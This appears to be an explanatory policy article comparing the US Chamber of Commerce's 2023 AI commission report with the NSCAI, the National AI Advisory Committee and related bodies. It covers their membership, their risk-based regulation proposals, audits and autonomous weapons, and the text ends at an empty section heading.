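# The US Chamber of Commerce AI Commission compared with three other US AI policy bodies

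## The Chamber of Commerce commission and its 2023 report

In January 2022, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, assembled the twelve-member Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation to recommend AI policy. Three other bodies in Washington took up the same subject around that time. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defense law, and the NSCAI delivered its final report in March 2021. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a standing committee that advises the president under a 2020 statute, began work in spring 2022. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened the AI Insight Forums, nine closed-door Senate sessions, from September to December 2023.

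Congress sets the questions and deadline for a statutory body, while a private commission gets them from its sponsor. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a 1972 law, requires committees that advise the president or federal agencies to hold open meetings, release their records and keep a membership that is fairly balanced in viewpoint. It covers groups that the executive branch sets up or uses, so it doesn't apply to a panel that a trade association assembles on its own or to a meeting of senators. The Chamber could therefore pick its commissioners however it liked, and they had no legal duty to show how they reached their conclusions.

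In this comparison, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which one company trains and many others build on. Frontier risk means the risk of severe, large-scale harm from these models, for example if a model helps someone make biological weapons or its operators can no longer control it.

Public attention to frontier AI risk rose sharply in the middle of this period. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, four months after the Chamber's commissioners held their last hearing. In March 2023, an open letter called on AI labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The commission published its report before either warning.

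### Who sat on it and whom it heard

John Delaney, a former Democratic congressman from Maryland, and Mike Ferguson, a former Republican congressman from New Jersey, chaired the commission. Of the ten commissioners, five worked for companies (Salesforce, LiveRamp, Bank of America, LinkedIn and IBM), three for think tanks (the Brookings Institution, the American Enterprise Institute and the R Street Institute) and two for universities (the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon). Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, also sat on the NAIAC. Nobody came from a union, a civil rights group or a company building frontier models.

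The witness list was broader. The commissioners held five hearings in 2022: Austin on March 10, Cleveland on April 28, Palo Alto on May 9, London on June 13 and Washington on July 21. By their own count, they heard more than 87 witnesses. The Cleveland hearing covered health care and jobs, and the Washington hearing covered patents and national security. The Palo Alto hearing had the widest range of speakers, including Doug Bloch of the Teamsters union, Jacob Snow of the American Civil Liberties Union, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Jonathan Stray of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group that works on keeping advanced AI under human control. The commission also requested written comments three times, on how to define AI, how to balance fairness with innovation, and how AI would affect the workforce, but none of the requests was about the safety of the most capable systems.

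The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation* report appeared on March 9, 2023, a date confirmed by a law-firm summary on JD Supra. The commissioners called themselves independent, and according to a notice on the cover, the contents reflect the commission only. However, the head of the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), the Chamber's technology policy arm, wrote the foreword, and C_TEC's name is at the bottom of every other page. When C_TEC sent the report to a Senate subcommittee that May, its executive vice president, Quaadman (2023), wrote that "we commissioned" the commission and described its purpose as the Chamber's own.

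C_TEC also answered the commission's requests for comment, as outside companies and associations did, and 48 of the report's 545 footnotes cite those answers. A footnote doesn't prove influence, but one recommendation is easy to trace to C_TEC. C_TEC argued that a legal definition of AI should cover only software that learns and adapts over time, and the commissioners then recommended that definitions "should focus on systems that learn and adapt over time", citing C_TEC. They disagreed with their sponsor about disclosure. C_TEC had warned that reporting AI uses to the government might burden companies and resolve nothing, but the commissioners concluded that the law must require some disclosure because regulators cannot otherwise tell whether an opaque system breaks existing rules.

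### How the framework works

For a business lobby's panel, the starting point was fairly interventionist. The commissioners wrote that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy", and might also weaken individual rights and hold back useful technology. They then set out five "pillars" for any rules:

- Efficiency. Agencies should apply and enforce the laws they already have, on discrimination, consumer protection, privacy and so on, before Congress writes new ones.
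- Neutrality. New law should fill gaps, and it should address what an application does and what results from it, whatever technology lies underneath.
- Proportionality. Regulation should be risk-based, which means that the rules get stricter as the harm that a particular use of AI could do gets larger.
- Collegiality. Each agency should handle AI in its own field, but in coordination with the others. The commissioners suggested a joint body modeled on the committee that reviews foreign investments for security problems, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, supplying common definitions.
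- Flexibility. Government should encourage soft law, meaning non-binding standards, guidelines and best practices that industry develops with outside experts.

The commission relied heavily on the last of these, soft law. Because AI changes so quickly, the commissioners expected that in practice "the U.S. will largely rely on self-policing and self-regulation", and they cited the light regulation of the early internet as the precedent. They added that soft law would not rule out new statutes where the public needed protection.

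Most of the report's detail is in its discussion of proportionality. The commissioners proposed three tiers: low-to-medium risk, high risk and unacceptable risk. The draft EU AI Act at the time listed eight fields, such as education and employment, and classified specific AI systems within them as high-risk. The commissioners thought this too blunt. They named areas that deserve attention (legal rights, safety, freedom, and access to housing, education, employment and health care) but held that no use should count as high-risk merely because it falls in one of them. They wanted the tier to depend on the use's effect on individuals and communities.

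The commissioners gave companies the job of measuring that effect. In the named areas, the law would require a system's developer or user to write an impact assessment, which evaluates the harm the system may do. The assessment would determine whether the use is high-risk. If it is, the developer and the deployer would have to meet legal safeguards and disclosure requirements before launch, so that individual users don't have to protect themselves. If it isn't, soft law would suffice, such as NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The commissioners recognized that these rules might deter companies from building high-risk systems, including ones useful for national security, and suggested a legal safe harbor for firms that investigate risks thoroughly. They also acknowledged that agencies or an independent party might need to see the assessments to hold companies accountable.

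For practical reasons, the commissioners stopped short of recommending mandatory third-party audits, in which an outside body examines the system or the company. Cybersecurity auditors check a company against an established family of international standards, but AI had no equivalent in 2023. Without one, the commissioners argued, audit quality would vary widely and a company could shop around for an auditor with convenient methods. There was also no professional body to train AI auditors and enforce ethics among them, as there is in privacy and information security.

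This is a reasonable argument about timing, which the commissioners tied explicitly to "the absence of an agreed-upon framework", but it has weak points. They described NIST's framework as still under development, although ten pages later they gave its release date, January 26, 2023. The framework was voluntary and new, and it did not supply an audit standard by itself, but its release weakened the case for waiting. The commissioners also objected that a company that can choose a lenient auditor has a conflict of interest, but their preferred alternative, in which a company assesses itself, creates a greater one. Julie Dawson of the identity-verification company Yoti argued at the London hearing for external audits on roughly this ground, to make sure that firms identify risks properly. Much of the opposing case came from Evangelos Razis of Workday, which sells personnel software to employers.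 Twelve footnotes in the regulation chapter cite him, including the one that contrasts impact assessments with audits.

The commissioners were wary of bans. They would prohibit only uses that are already illegal, or extreme ones like those in the draft EU act, which included social scoring and the manipulation of children. They wrote that broader bans would let countries without such scruples take the lead in AI. They made one exception, writing that a ban on public access, "similar to controls on nuclear technology", might be useful if the government identified areas of AI that it should keep under its own control to prevent harm. They did not say what these areas might be or how to identify them.

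The last part of the scheme divides duties between the provider, which makes an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. A provider may sell a general tool with a low-risk purpose. The deployer decides when to use it, what data to give it, how to configure it and what to do with the output. The commissioners said that the deployer is therefore the one that knows the risk to the person affected, and they wanted any statute to spell out both roles.

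### A hiring tool and a general-purpose model

An example makes the consequences clearer. It is an illustration constructed here and does not come from the commission.

If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, existing law already applies. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, the employer can be liable if the tool screens out a disabled applicant who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation, even though another company built it. Employment is also one of the commission's named areas, so its scheme requires an impact assessment. If the ranking largely decides who gets an interview, the assessment should put the software in the high-risk tier, and the vendor and employer must meet the legal safeguards before they use it. The employer tells applicants about the tool, explains what it measures and lets them request an alternative. If the same software only schedules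 interviews, it probably stays in the lower tier. The commission's scheme doesn't require an outside examiner in either case, whereas a New York City law that the commissioners described at length requires an independent bias audit every year.

The neutrality pillar does not treat a general-purpose model, one that can draft letters, write code and answer questions about chemistry, as something to regulate in itself. The model is a general tool, and duties attach when a customer puts it to a particular use. A customer who builds a hiring tool on it is in the same position as the employer above. But if a user asks the model for help with a dangerous pathogen, there is no deployer in the ordinary sense to write an assessment, and the potential victims are a whole population rather than an applicant who could be notified. The scheme doesn't exclude such cases, since "safety" is among the named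 areas and the nuclear exception could in principle reach a model like this. However, it doesn't provide for testing the model for dangerous abilities before release.

### What the commissioners wrote about safety

The recommendation headed "Lead the way in AI safety" is in the national security chapter. It covers only weapons and other military systems, although the commissioners observed that machine-learning systems in general "often fail in unpredictable and unknowable ways", with possibly catastrophic consequences in military use. They urged heavy investment in testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that a system does what it is meant to do. They also called for international norms of openness about how countries test such systems. Part of the aim was to keep an accident from escalating into a conflict.

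Frontier risk is absent from the rest of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce report. A few passages come near it:

- The commissioners called generative models, which "will underlie many new AI systems", a pressing issue that cuts across agencies, and asked for coordination.
- They discussed large language models as a problem of access. Only rich organizations can handle the huge data sets involved, and wider access would help small companies compete and let outsiders check the data for privacy, bias and copyright problems.
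- They reproduced the Defense Department's 2020 principle that the military must be able to switch off a system that shows unintended behavior. This is the closest thing to loss of control in the document.
- They cited the NSCAI's warning that the government was unprepared for AI-enabled threats.

The pages on regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings where companies and regulators try out new systems together, deal with regional innovation hubs, an insurer's collection of anonymized health data, and ways to learn which assessments suit which sector. They do not cover testing dangerous models, though that topic might seem to fit there.

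The hearings took place before ChatGPT, which explains some of the gap, but the commissioners were still revising the report in early 2023. They included NIST's January framework and mentioned ChatGPT alongside Alexa and Siri in a list of everyday conveniences. They had also heard from two witnesses, Brundage and Stray, from organizations that worked on the hazards of advanced AI. No footnote cites Brundage, and the only one that cites Stray supports a point about transparency, that rulemakers should work out how to answer the most worrying questions before they regulate algorithms in detail. The published report contains no transcript, so it's possible that neither man raised frontier risk. The commission's choice to ask about definitions, fairness and jobs probably mattered at least as much as the timing, because witnesses mostly address what they are asked about.

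### Defense and criticism

Adam Thierer, the commissioner from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, defended the report on the day of its release in the institute's *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward*. He argued mainly that policymakers should be humble about what they can predict, because digital products now change over weeks and months, the risks depend heavily on context, and nobody can foresee the next ones. In his view, a fixed statute will soon be outdated, and guidance that agencies and industry can keep revising is safer. He pointed out that NIST numbers its framework like software ("Version 1.0") because it expects to replace it. He also left room for court cases and "potentially some targeted new policies". Two days later he summarized his case in the Technology Liberation Front's *US Chamber AI Commission Launches* (2023),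 where he called the combination of the two documents a "uniquely American approach".

The argument works well for harms that people can notice and correct. If guidance on hiring software is too weak, an agency can tighten it, and courts can compensate some of the applicants. The argument works less well for very large or irreversible harms, because the rules would be revised only after the damage was done. For those harms, uncertainty about the future is as much a reason to test before release as to hold off on rules. Thierer's list of concerns ranged from privacy and discrimination to physical safety and disinformation, and his approach is at least defensible for most of them.

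Civil society groups had a more basic objection to risk-based regulation. They argued that it fails to address broad and grave risks to fundamental rights and leads companies to weigh their own operational risk. They wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to build or deploy a system would have to show that it won't violate the rights of a particular group or of society at large. The commissioners reported this objection but still adopted the risk-based approach. They used the groups' list of sensitive areas but did not reverse the burden of proof, except that a company must write the assessment.

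### The Chamber's position since 2023

The Chamber used the report to present its views to Congress. Quaadman submitted it on May 15, 2023 for the next day's Senate hearing on rules for AI, where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Montgomery, the IBM commissioner, testified. The pause letter had come out nearly two months earlier, but the covering letter for the report mentions neither frontier models nor severe risks. It describes the report's approach as risk-based, using existing law and filling the gaps, and includes a forecast that AI may add $13 trillion to global output over the next decade.

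In 2023 the commissioners complained that state and local governments were creating an "uneven patchwork" of rules while the federal government failed to act, and they called for federal action. In 2025 the Chamber supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill that July. The complaint was the same as in 2023, but the proposed remedy was different, because the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal framework.

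By late 2026 the Chamber was also examining whether competing AI labs may talk to each other about safety, a question its commission had never considered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies over their leaders' public support for slowing down, according to the Associated Press report "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown". For "AI & Antitrust", published in November 2026, the Chamber asked antitrust experts about the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators. Their views don't commit the Chamber, but preferring guidance to new law is close to what its commission recommended for AI generally.

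Audits are where events have moved furthest from the 2023 report. In December 2026, Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The agreement implements voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September. The commissioners objected only to a legal mandate, so a voluntary promise does not contradict their position, and they might well have called it soft law.

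The commissioners wanted agreed standards to come before any mandate, because they expected that auditors would otherwise differ widely in quality and companies would pick the ones whose methods suited them. Under the new commitments, the deadline for hiring the auditors comes a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. The new commitments also apply to the companies, several of them frontier developers, regardless of how customers use their models, while the 2023 scheme tied its duties to particular uses.

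## The National Security Commission on AI, 2019–21

The NSCAI had already closed when the Chamber's commissioners held their first hearing, but they cited its work and heard from two of its former staff. Congress created the commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, as an independent body inside the executive branch. Congress instructed it to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defense, as quoted by the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The commission began work in March 2019, delivered its final report on March 1, 2021 and dissolved that October.

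With this mandate, Congress set much of the commission's agenda by asking how the country should advance AI for defense rather than how to regulate the companies that build it.

### Fifteen commissioners, five from big technology companies

Members of Congress appointed twelve of the fifteen commissioners, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

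Four commissioners held senior jobs at large technology companies: Andy Jassy at Amazon, Andrew Moore at Google, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Safra Catz at Oracle. Schmidt brought the total to five of the fifteen commissioners. Two more were investors. Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist, and Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. The other eight were former officials or came from universities and research institutes.

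Five of the twelve members of the Chamber's "business-led" commission worked for companies. That was only a slightly larger share than on the NSCAI, or a slightly smaller one if the NSCAI's two investors are counted. The NSCAI's companies were also closer to the frontier of AI research. The bigger difference was that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing to the government, so they stood to gain from much of the spending that the NSCAI recommended.

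Commissioners Moore and Horvitz abstained from chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Chapter 2 covers the digital foundations the military needs for AI, and chapter 11 covers research funding and a national computing infrastructure for researchers. Jassy and Catz also worked for companies in the same market.

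### The lawsuit over secrecy

In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research group, asked the commission for its records and for advance notice of its meetings. EPIC sued two weeks later, alleging that the commission "has operated almost entirely in secret".

The government first argued that the commission was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request an agency's existing records. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument in December 2019 because Congress had placed the commission in the executive branch. The government then argued that a FOIA agency could not also be an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020 and ruled that both laws applied.

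The commission held its first public meeting on July 20, 2020, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). By then it had published an interim report and its first set of recommendations. The parties settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021), four months after the final report. Because the NSCAI was a government body, outsiders could sue it under a law that did not apply to the Chamber, but its status did not make it open from the start.

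### Competition with China and public money

The final report runs to 756 pages in two parts, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". In NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), released that January, the commissioners described China as a competitor with the "might, talent, and ambition" to challenge American leadership, and thought it could become the leading AI power within a decade. They did not want to cut all ties with China, since American and Chinese researchers depend on each other's work. They also concluded that the market alone would not win the competition and that even large technology firms could not match the Chinese state's resources.

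NSCAI's goal was for the military to be "AI-ready" by 2025, which *The Final Report* defines as having the foundations for widespread use of AI in place across the Defense Department.

The commissioners also proposed doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, for a five-year total of $62 billion. The $32 billion figure, which senators later took up, would have put spending on AI research roughly level with spending on biomedical research. The commissioners also wanted $35 billion in federal investment and incentives for domestic chip manufacturing, a technology council led by the vice president, and green cards for everyone who earns an AI doctorate at an accredited American university.

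The NSCAI's commissioners feared that the government would buy too little AI and buy it too slowly. Regulation of private companies was a secondary issue for them. The Chamber's commissioners, by contrast, worried mostly about unclear and conflicting rules for companies.

Critics objected to the focus on China. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* argued that the report reinforced a belief, already common in both parties, that the United States was in a long struggle for supremacy. Before the commission finished, GCRI, FLI and CHAI, three organizations that work on catastrophic risk and AI safety, had warned it about this in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). They accepted that the country should keep its technological edge, but argued that great power competition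 "cannot be the sole focus" of security policy, because a race could push governments to deploy unsafe systems and start unintended conflicts.

### "Justified confidence"

Most of NSCAI's general safety content is in chapter 7, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. The term "justified confidence" comes from an international engineering standard, under which people need grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. The commissioners argued that if AI systems fail unpredictably, commanders won't use them and Congress won't fund them. They made recommendations in five areas.

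- Robustness. AI systems are often brittle at the edge of what they can do, and it is hard to know in advance where that edge is. The commissioners wanted more research on security, robustness and interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs). They also wanted designs that limit the damage when one component fails, with continuous monitoring and aggressive stress tests.
- Human-AI teaming. People trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others. National security laboratories should study how to measure the performance of mixed teams and when a person and a machine should hand control to each other.
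- TEVV. The methods for testing older systems don't give enough assurance for AI, and agencies had no common metrics for trustworthiness. The Defense Department should test continuously and build or update physical and virtual test ranges. NIST should supply standards, metrics and tools, and refresh them regularly.
- Leadership. Only the Defense Department had a dedicated head of responsible AI, while staff elsewhere typically did the job part-time as volunteers. Every department critical to national security, and every branch of the armed services, should appoint a full-time senior official.
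- Accountability. Agencies should be able to monitor systems while they run. The commissioners called for auditing and reporting requirements, a review process for the riskiest systems, protected ways for staff to raise concerns, and appeals for people whom a system's decisions affect.

The NSCAI's proposals for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) are more useful to an official than the Chamber commission's short recommendation for military systems, because they specify which agencies should do the work and what they should build. They cover intelligence and other security agencies as well as the military.

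The two bodies seem to disagree about audits because they were considering different cases. The NSCAI wanted audits of systems that the government itself uses, and a government can require these audits in its contracts. The Chamber's commissioners were considering a legal duty on private companies. Neither body proposed that a company test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities before selling it to the public.

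### Autonomous weapons

The NSCAI's 2019 interim report discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The commissioners denied "glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare" (Breaking Defense, 2019) but argued that rivals' choices forced the United States to consider it.

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* gives the commissioners' final position, which is that the law of war permits such weapons if a human authorizes their use and engineers have designed and tested them properly. Once a commander has approved an attack on a group of targets, the weapon may complete the remaining steps alone. How often it needs further approval depends on the setting. A weapon that stays in a city for a long time may need more frequent human checks than one operating underwater, where there are fewer people and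 fewer surprises. The commissioners opposed requiring approval at every step because commanders might switch to unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

The commission rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons for three reasons. First, governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Second, nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, which no military is likely to allow. Third, the commission expected Russia and China to break their promises, so a treaty would mostly restrain countries that obey international law and could divide the United States from allies who signed it.

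Critics doubted the commission's premise that autonomous weapons can comply with the law. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the commission's view with that of human rights and arms control advocates, who think fully autonomous weapons can't be trusted to follow the law. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* argued that the commissioners recognized unpredictability as a cause of escalation between states but gave too little attention to what it means for civilians. The person who launches such a weapon doesn't choose the specific target, so it is harder to judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful.

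The commissioners' report gives this objection some support. In chapter 4 they judged that existing Defense Department procedures can ensure that autonomous weapons are safe and reliable, but in chapter 7 they wrote that AI needs "an entirely new type of TEVV". They linked the two by recommending that the department adapt its testing, so their confidence in chapter 4 rests partly on methods that did not yet exist.

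The commissioners did accept a limit on AI in nuclear launches. They asked the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorize a launch, and to press Russia and China to do the same. Nobody could verify this pledge either, but the commissioners argued that it would still help, because each country has less reason to automate its launch system if it believes the others haven't. The same reasoning could apply to some conventional weapons. But the nuclear pledge required no change in US policy, which already left the decision to humans, while a ban on autonomous weapons would have required the United States to give up weapons it wanted.

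The remaining proposals were talks with Russia and China about accidental escalation, standards agreed with allies, and research on how to verify future agreements and stop these weapons from spreading.

### More general AI and alignment

The commissioners' January 2021 draft has one paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad, human-like abilities. They expected an "enormous impact" on the economy, society and security if researchers achieved it, but wrote that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They encouraged the United States to pursue AGI, and the paragraph contains no warning about it. In the final text, they acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match human ones.

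In a September 2020 comment to the commission, GCRI, FLI and CHAI listed a mismatch between an AI system's objectives and human goals as one possible cause of failure in power grids and nuclear command systems.

An appendix deals with alignment in a broader and milder sense. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) is an extended version of it. The first section covers aligning AI systems with American values and the rule of law, including how to encode objectives and trade-offs so that a running system respects them. The main worked example is software that helps the military evaluate and promote its personnel, where the danger is hidden bias. Hidden bias is a very different problem from loss of control, although in both a system pursues the wrong objective.

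All of this is a very small part of a 756-page report. It is still more than the Chamber's commissioners wrote about the same danger two years later, even though the NSCAI finished 20 months before ChatGPT came out.

### From the NSCAI to the Chamber and after

Rama Elluru, who co-wrote *Key Considerations* with three others, also directly links the two commissions. When the NSCAI dissolved, Schmidt founded a nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). According to AI Today (2025), Henry Kissinger had suggested reviving the model of an earlier study project to focus on AI and the threat from China, and Schmidt brought his NSCAI team with him. Elluru and Ylli Bajraktari, the NSCAI's executive director, both joined SCSP and then testified to the Chamber's commission.

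Their testimony may help explain why the Chamber's national security chapter, like the NSCAI's work, emphasizes TEVV and warns that the government is unprepared. The Chamber's commissioners could also have taken both points from the NSCAI's published report. They did not take up its call for alignment research.

The federal government acted on some of the NSCAI's recommendations but not others. Congress wrote many of the early ones into the defense authorization act for 2021. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, slightly more than the commissioners had requested, though many others had also called for such funding. The Defense Department committed to human control over nuclear launch decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. However, Congress did not fund the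 proposed yearly doubling of research money or create the proposed academy to train digital experts for government service.

SCSP has kept the NSCAI's focus on competition. In a January memo on AGI, SCSP (2025) considered which government was better organized to benefit from AGI's arrival, and pointed to two Chinese national programs that openly aim to build it. SCSP described one of them as dedicated to "safe and controllable" AGI.

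In a 2025 poll that SCSP ran with Gallup, 97% of Americans agreed that AI should be subject to safety rules, and 80% supported such rules even if they slowed development, according to Torres (2026) in *AI Safety Briefing*. The poll does not commit SCSP to any policy.

Others in the national security field have since written much more about alignment than the NSCAI did. In March 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Off Target*, a working paper devoted to the subject. It treats misaligned frontier models as a problem for the agencies adopting them.

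## The National AI Advisory Committee

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of the defense authorization act for 2021, created the NAIAC to advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office, a small White House office that coordinates federal AI work. The act listed thirteen subjects for the committee's advice, including competitiveness, the workforce, legal accountability for AI systems, and whether the government was dealing adequately with safety and security. Another was the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence".

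The commerce secretary appoints members for three-year terms after consulting other departments, and NIST administers the committee. According to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023), 487 nominations arrived in time for the first round of appointments. Members receive no pay and cannot be registered lobbyists. They must file financial disclosures and stay out of matters in which they have a financial interest, unless they get a waiver. FACA applies, so the committee meets in public. It held three public meetings in its first year and had received 51 public comments by March 2023.

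The committee can only advise the government. The act called for a first report within a year of its enactment in January 2021, but the secretary did not appoint the members until April 2022, and they reported in May 2023.

### The 26 members

Miriam Vogel of EqualAI, a nonprofit that works against bias in AI, chaired the committee, and James Manyika of Google was vice chair. The committee had 26 members at the time of its first report, a 27th, Zoë Baird, having left in October 2022 for a job at the Commerce Department.

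| Sector | Members | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Anthropic, IBM, Salesforce, Workday, SAS, DataRobot, Credo AI, Vera |
| Universities | 7 | Stanford, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Ohio State, Rice, UC San Diego, Brooklyn Law School |
| Nonprofits | 5 | EqualAI, Special Competitive Studies Project, Data & Society, AIandYou, Benefits Data Trust |
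| Trade associations | 1 | BSA (The Software Alliance) |
| Unions | 1 | AFL-CIO |

Companies employed 46% of the members the commerce secretary picked for the committee, compared with 42% of those the Chamber, a business lobby, picked for its commission. The committee's share rises to half if the software industry's trade association counts as business.

The rest of the NAIAC's membership differed from that of the Chamber's commission. It included Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute that studies how automated systems affect vulnerable groups. It also included people from companies that build frontier models, such as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who later took part in the Senate's Insight Forums. The Chamber's commission had nobody from any of these groups. Some companies on the NAIAC also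 had different interests from others. Credo AI and Vera sell tools for managing AI risk, so stricter rules could bring them customers.

Christina Montgomery of IBM was the only person to serve on both bodies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Launches Bipartisan Commission on Artificial Intelligence to Advance U.S. Leadership* (2022) named her as one of the first nine commissioners, three months before the commerce secretary appointed her to the NAIAC. In her individual statement in the Year 1 report, she wrote that IBM had advocated risk-based regulation, an approach the Chamber's commissioners also chose.

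There were looser connections too:

- Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethics officer, sat on the NAIAC, and Rachel Gillum from the company's ethics office sat on the Chamber's commission.
- Sayan Chakraborty, the co-president of Workday, was a NAIAC member. The committee also thanked Evangelos Razis, the Workday witness whose arguments about audits the Chamber's commissioners had relied on, for supporting its work.
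- Chris Meserole, a Chamber commissioner from the Brookings Institution, testified to the NAIAC in 2024 as head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers.

The NSCAI had links to the committee as well, through Bajraktari, its former executive director, and David Danks, a professor who had advised it.

### A report about the federal government

The members built their first report around "trustworthy AI", a term they took from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure, accountable, explainable and fair, and it protects privacy. The report has 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes: trustworthy AI, research, the workforce and international cooperation.

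Most of the actions are changes to the federal government itself, because the members thought it was badly organized for the job. The National AI Initiative Office had lacked a director since August 2022 and had run for most of its existence with three full-time staff on loan from elsewhere. A 2019 executive order had required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI, but 36 of 40 major agencies had not done so.

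The committee asked for a chief responsible AI officer for the whole government, a senior AI official in each agency, and proper funding for NIST. It also wanted the technology council that the NSCAI had proposed two years earlier, possibly led by the vice president. It supported a national research resource to give students, small companies and nonprofits access to data and computing power.

The Chamber's commissioners had reported two months earlier, and the two bodies agreed on a good deal, including that agencies should apply existing law to AI. The Chamber's commissioners argued that enforcement would give companies regulatory certainty and show lawmakers where the gaps were. The NAIAC's members looked at whether the agencies had enough staff to enforce the law. The Justice Department's civil rights division listed one attorney for its AI work and had asked for 24 full-time employees.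 The members supported its request for at least $4.45 million more. They also noted that companies hold most of the evidence of algorithmic discrimination, and suggested exploring whether civil rights investigators need the power to demand documents, as antitrust investigators can.

Both bodies also relied on NIST's voluntary framework, which the Chamber's commissioners had treated as soft law, but the NAIAC wanted the government to promote it more actively. The NAIAC recommended an executive order telling at least three agencies to try the framework and report back within a year. It also suggested using procurement rules and conditions on federal funding to get companies to use it. Companies seeking government contracts might then have to adopt the framework or something similar.

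On workers, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission recommended better data on AI's effects, more AI education, retraining, and changes to skilled-worker visas. The NAIAC also wanted immigration reform and better data, detailed enough to show conditions in individual regions. But four of its six workforce actions concern the government's own staff, including an academy for digital civil servants, another idea from the NSCAI. The committee asked the Labor Department to pay attention to gig workers but proposed no new limits on how employers use AI to hire, monitor or fire people.

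### The separate statement on rights

Four members thought this was not enough. Haven, Ballantyne, Liz O'Sullivan of Vera and Frank Pasquale of Brooklyn Law School wrote a joint statement for the section of individual views. Haven's institute, Data & Society, republished it as *Member Perspective*. The four welcomed many of the recommendations but objected that the committee had no underlying set of values. They had argued for basing its work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document from October 2022, and considered the references to it in the final text insufficient.

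They wanted the United States to put "civil and human rights over corporate concerns". They called for Congress to legislate, starting with data privacy, and for audits and impact assessments with public participation and remedies for people who are harmed. They also wanted protection for workers whose employers use algorithms to hire, fire and monitor them, and they objected that the report did not address criminal justice. Congress had assigned that subject to a separate subcommittee on law enforcement, whose members the commerce secretary did not appoint until April 2023.

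O'Sullivan ran a company, and most of the academics and nonprofit leaders did not sign, so the split was not simply between business and everyone else.

The committee's later publications, listed in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), moved somewhat toward the four. In October 2023 the committee recommended implementing NIST's framework "with a Rights-Respecting Approach", and a working group on rights-respecting AI published its own document. In February 2024 the committee recommended narrowing two exceptions that let agencies leave AI systems out of their public inventories, including an exception for sensitive law enforcement uses. That September it made a recommendation on field tests of AI tools for law enforcement.

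The committee gave less attention to workers. Its formal recommendations in this area were about skills and careers. A document on "just transitions" for workers came out in October 2024 as a record of proceedings, not a formal recommendation.

### Catastrophic risk in 2023

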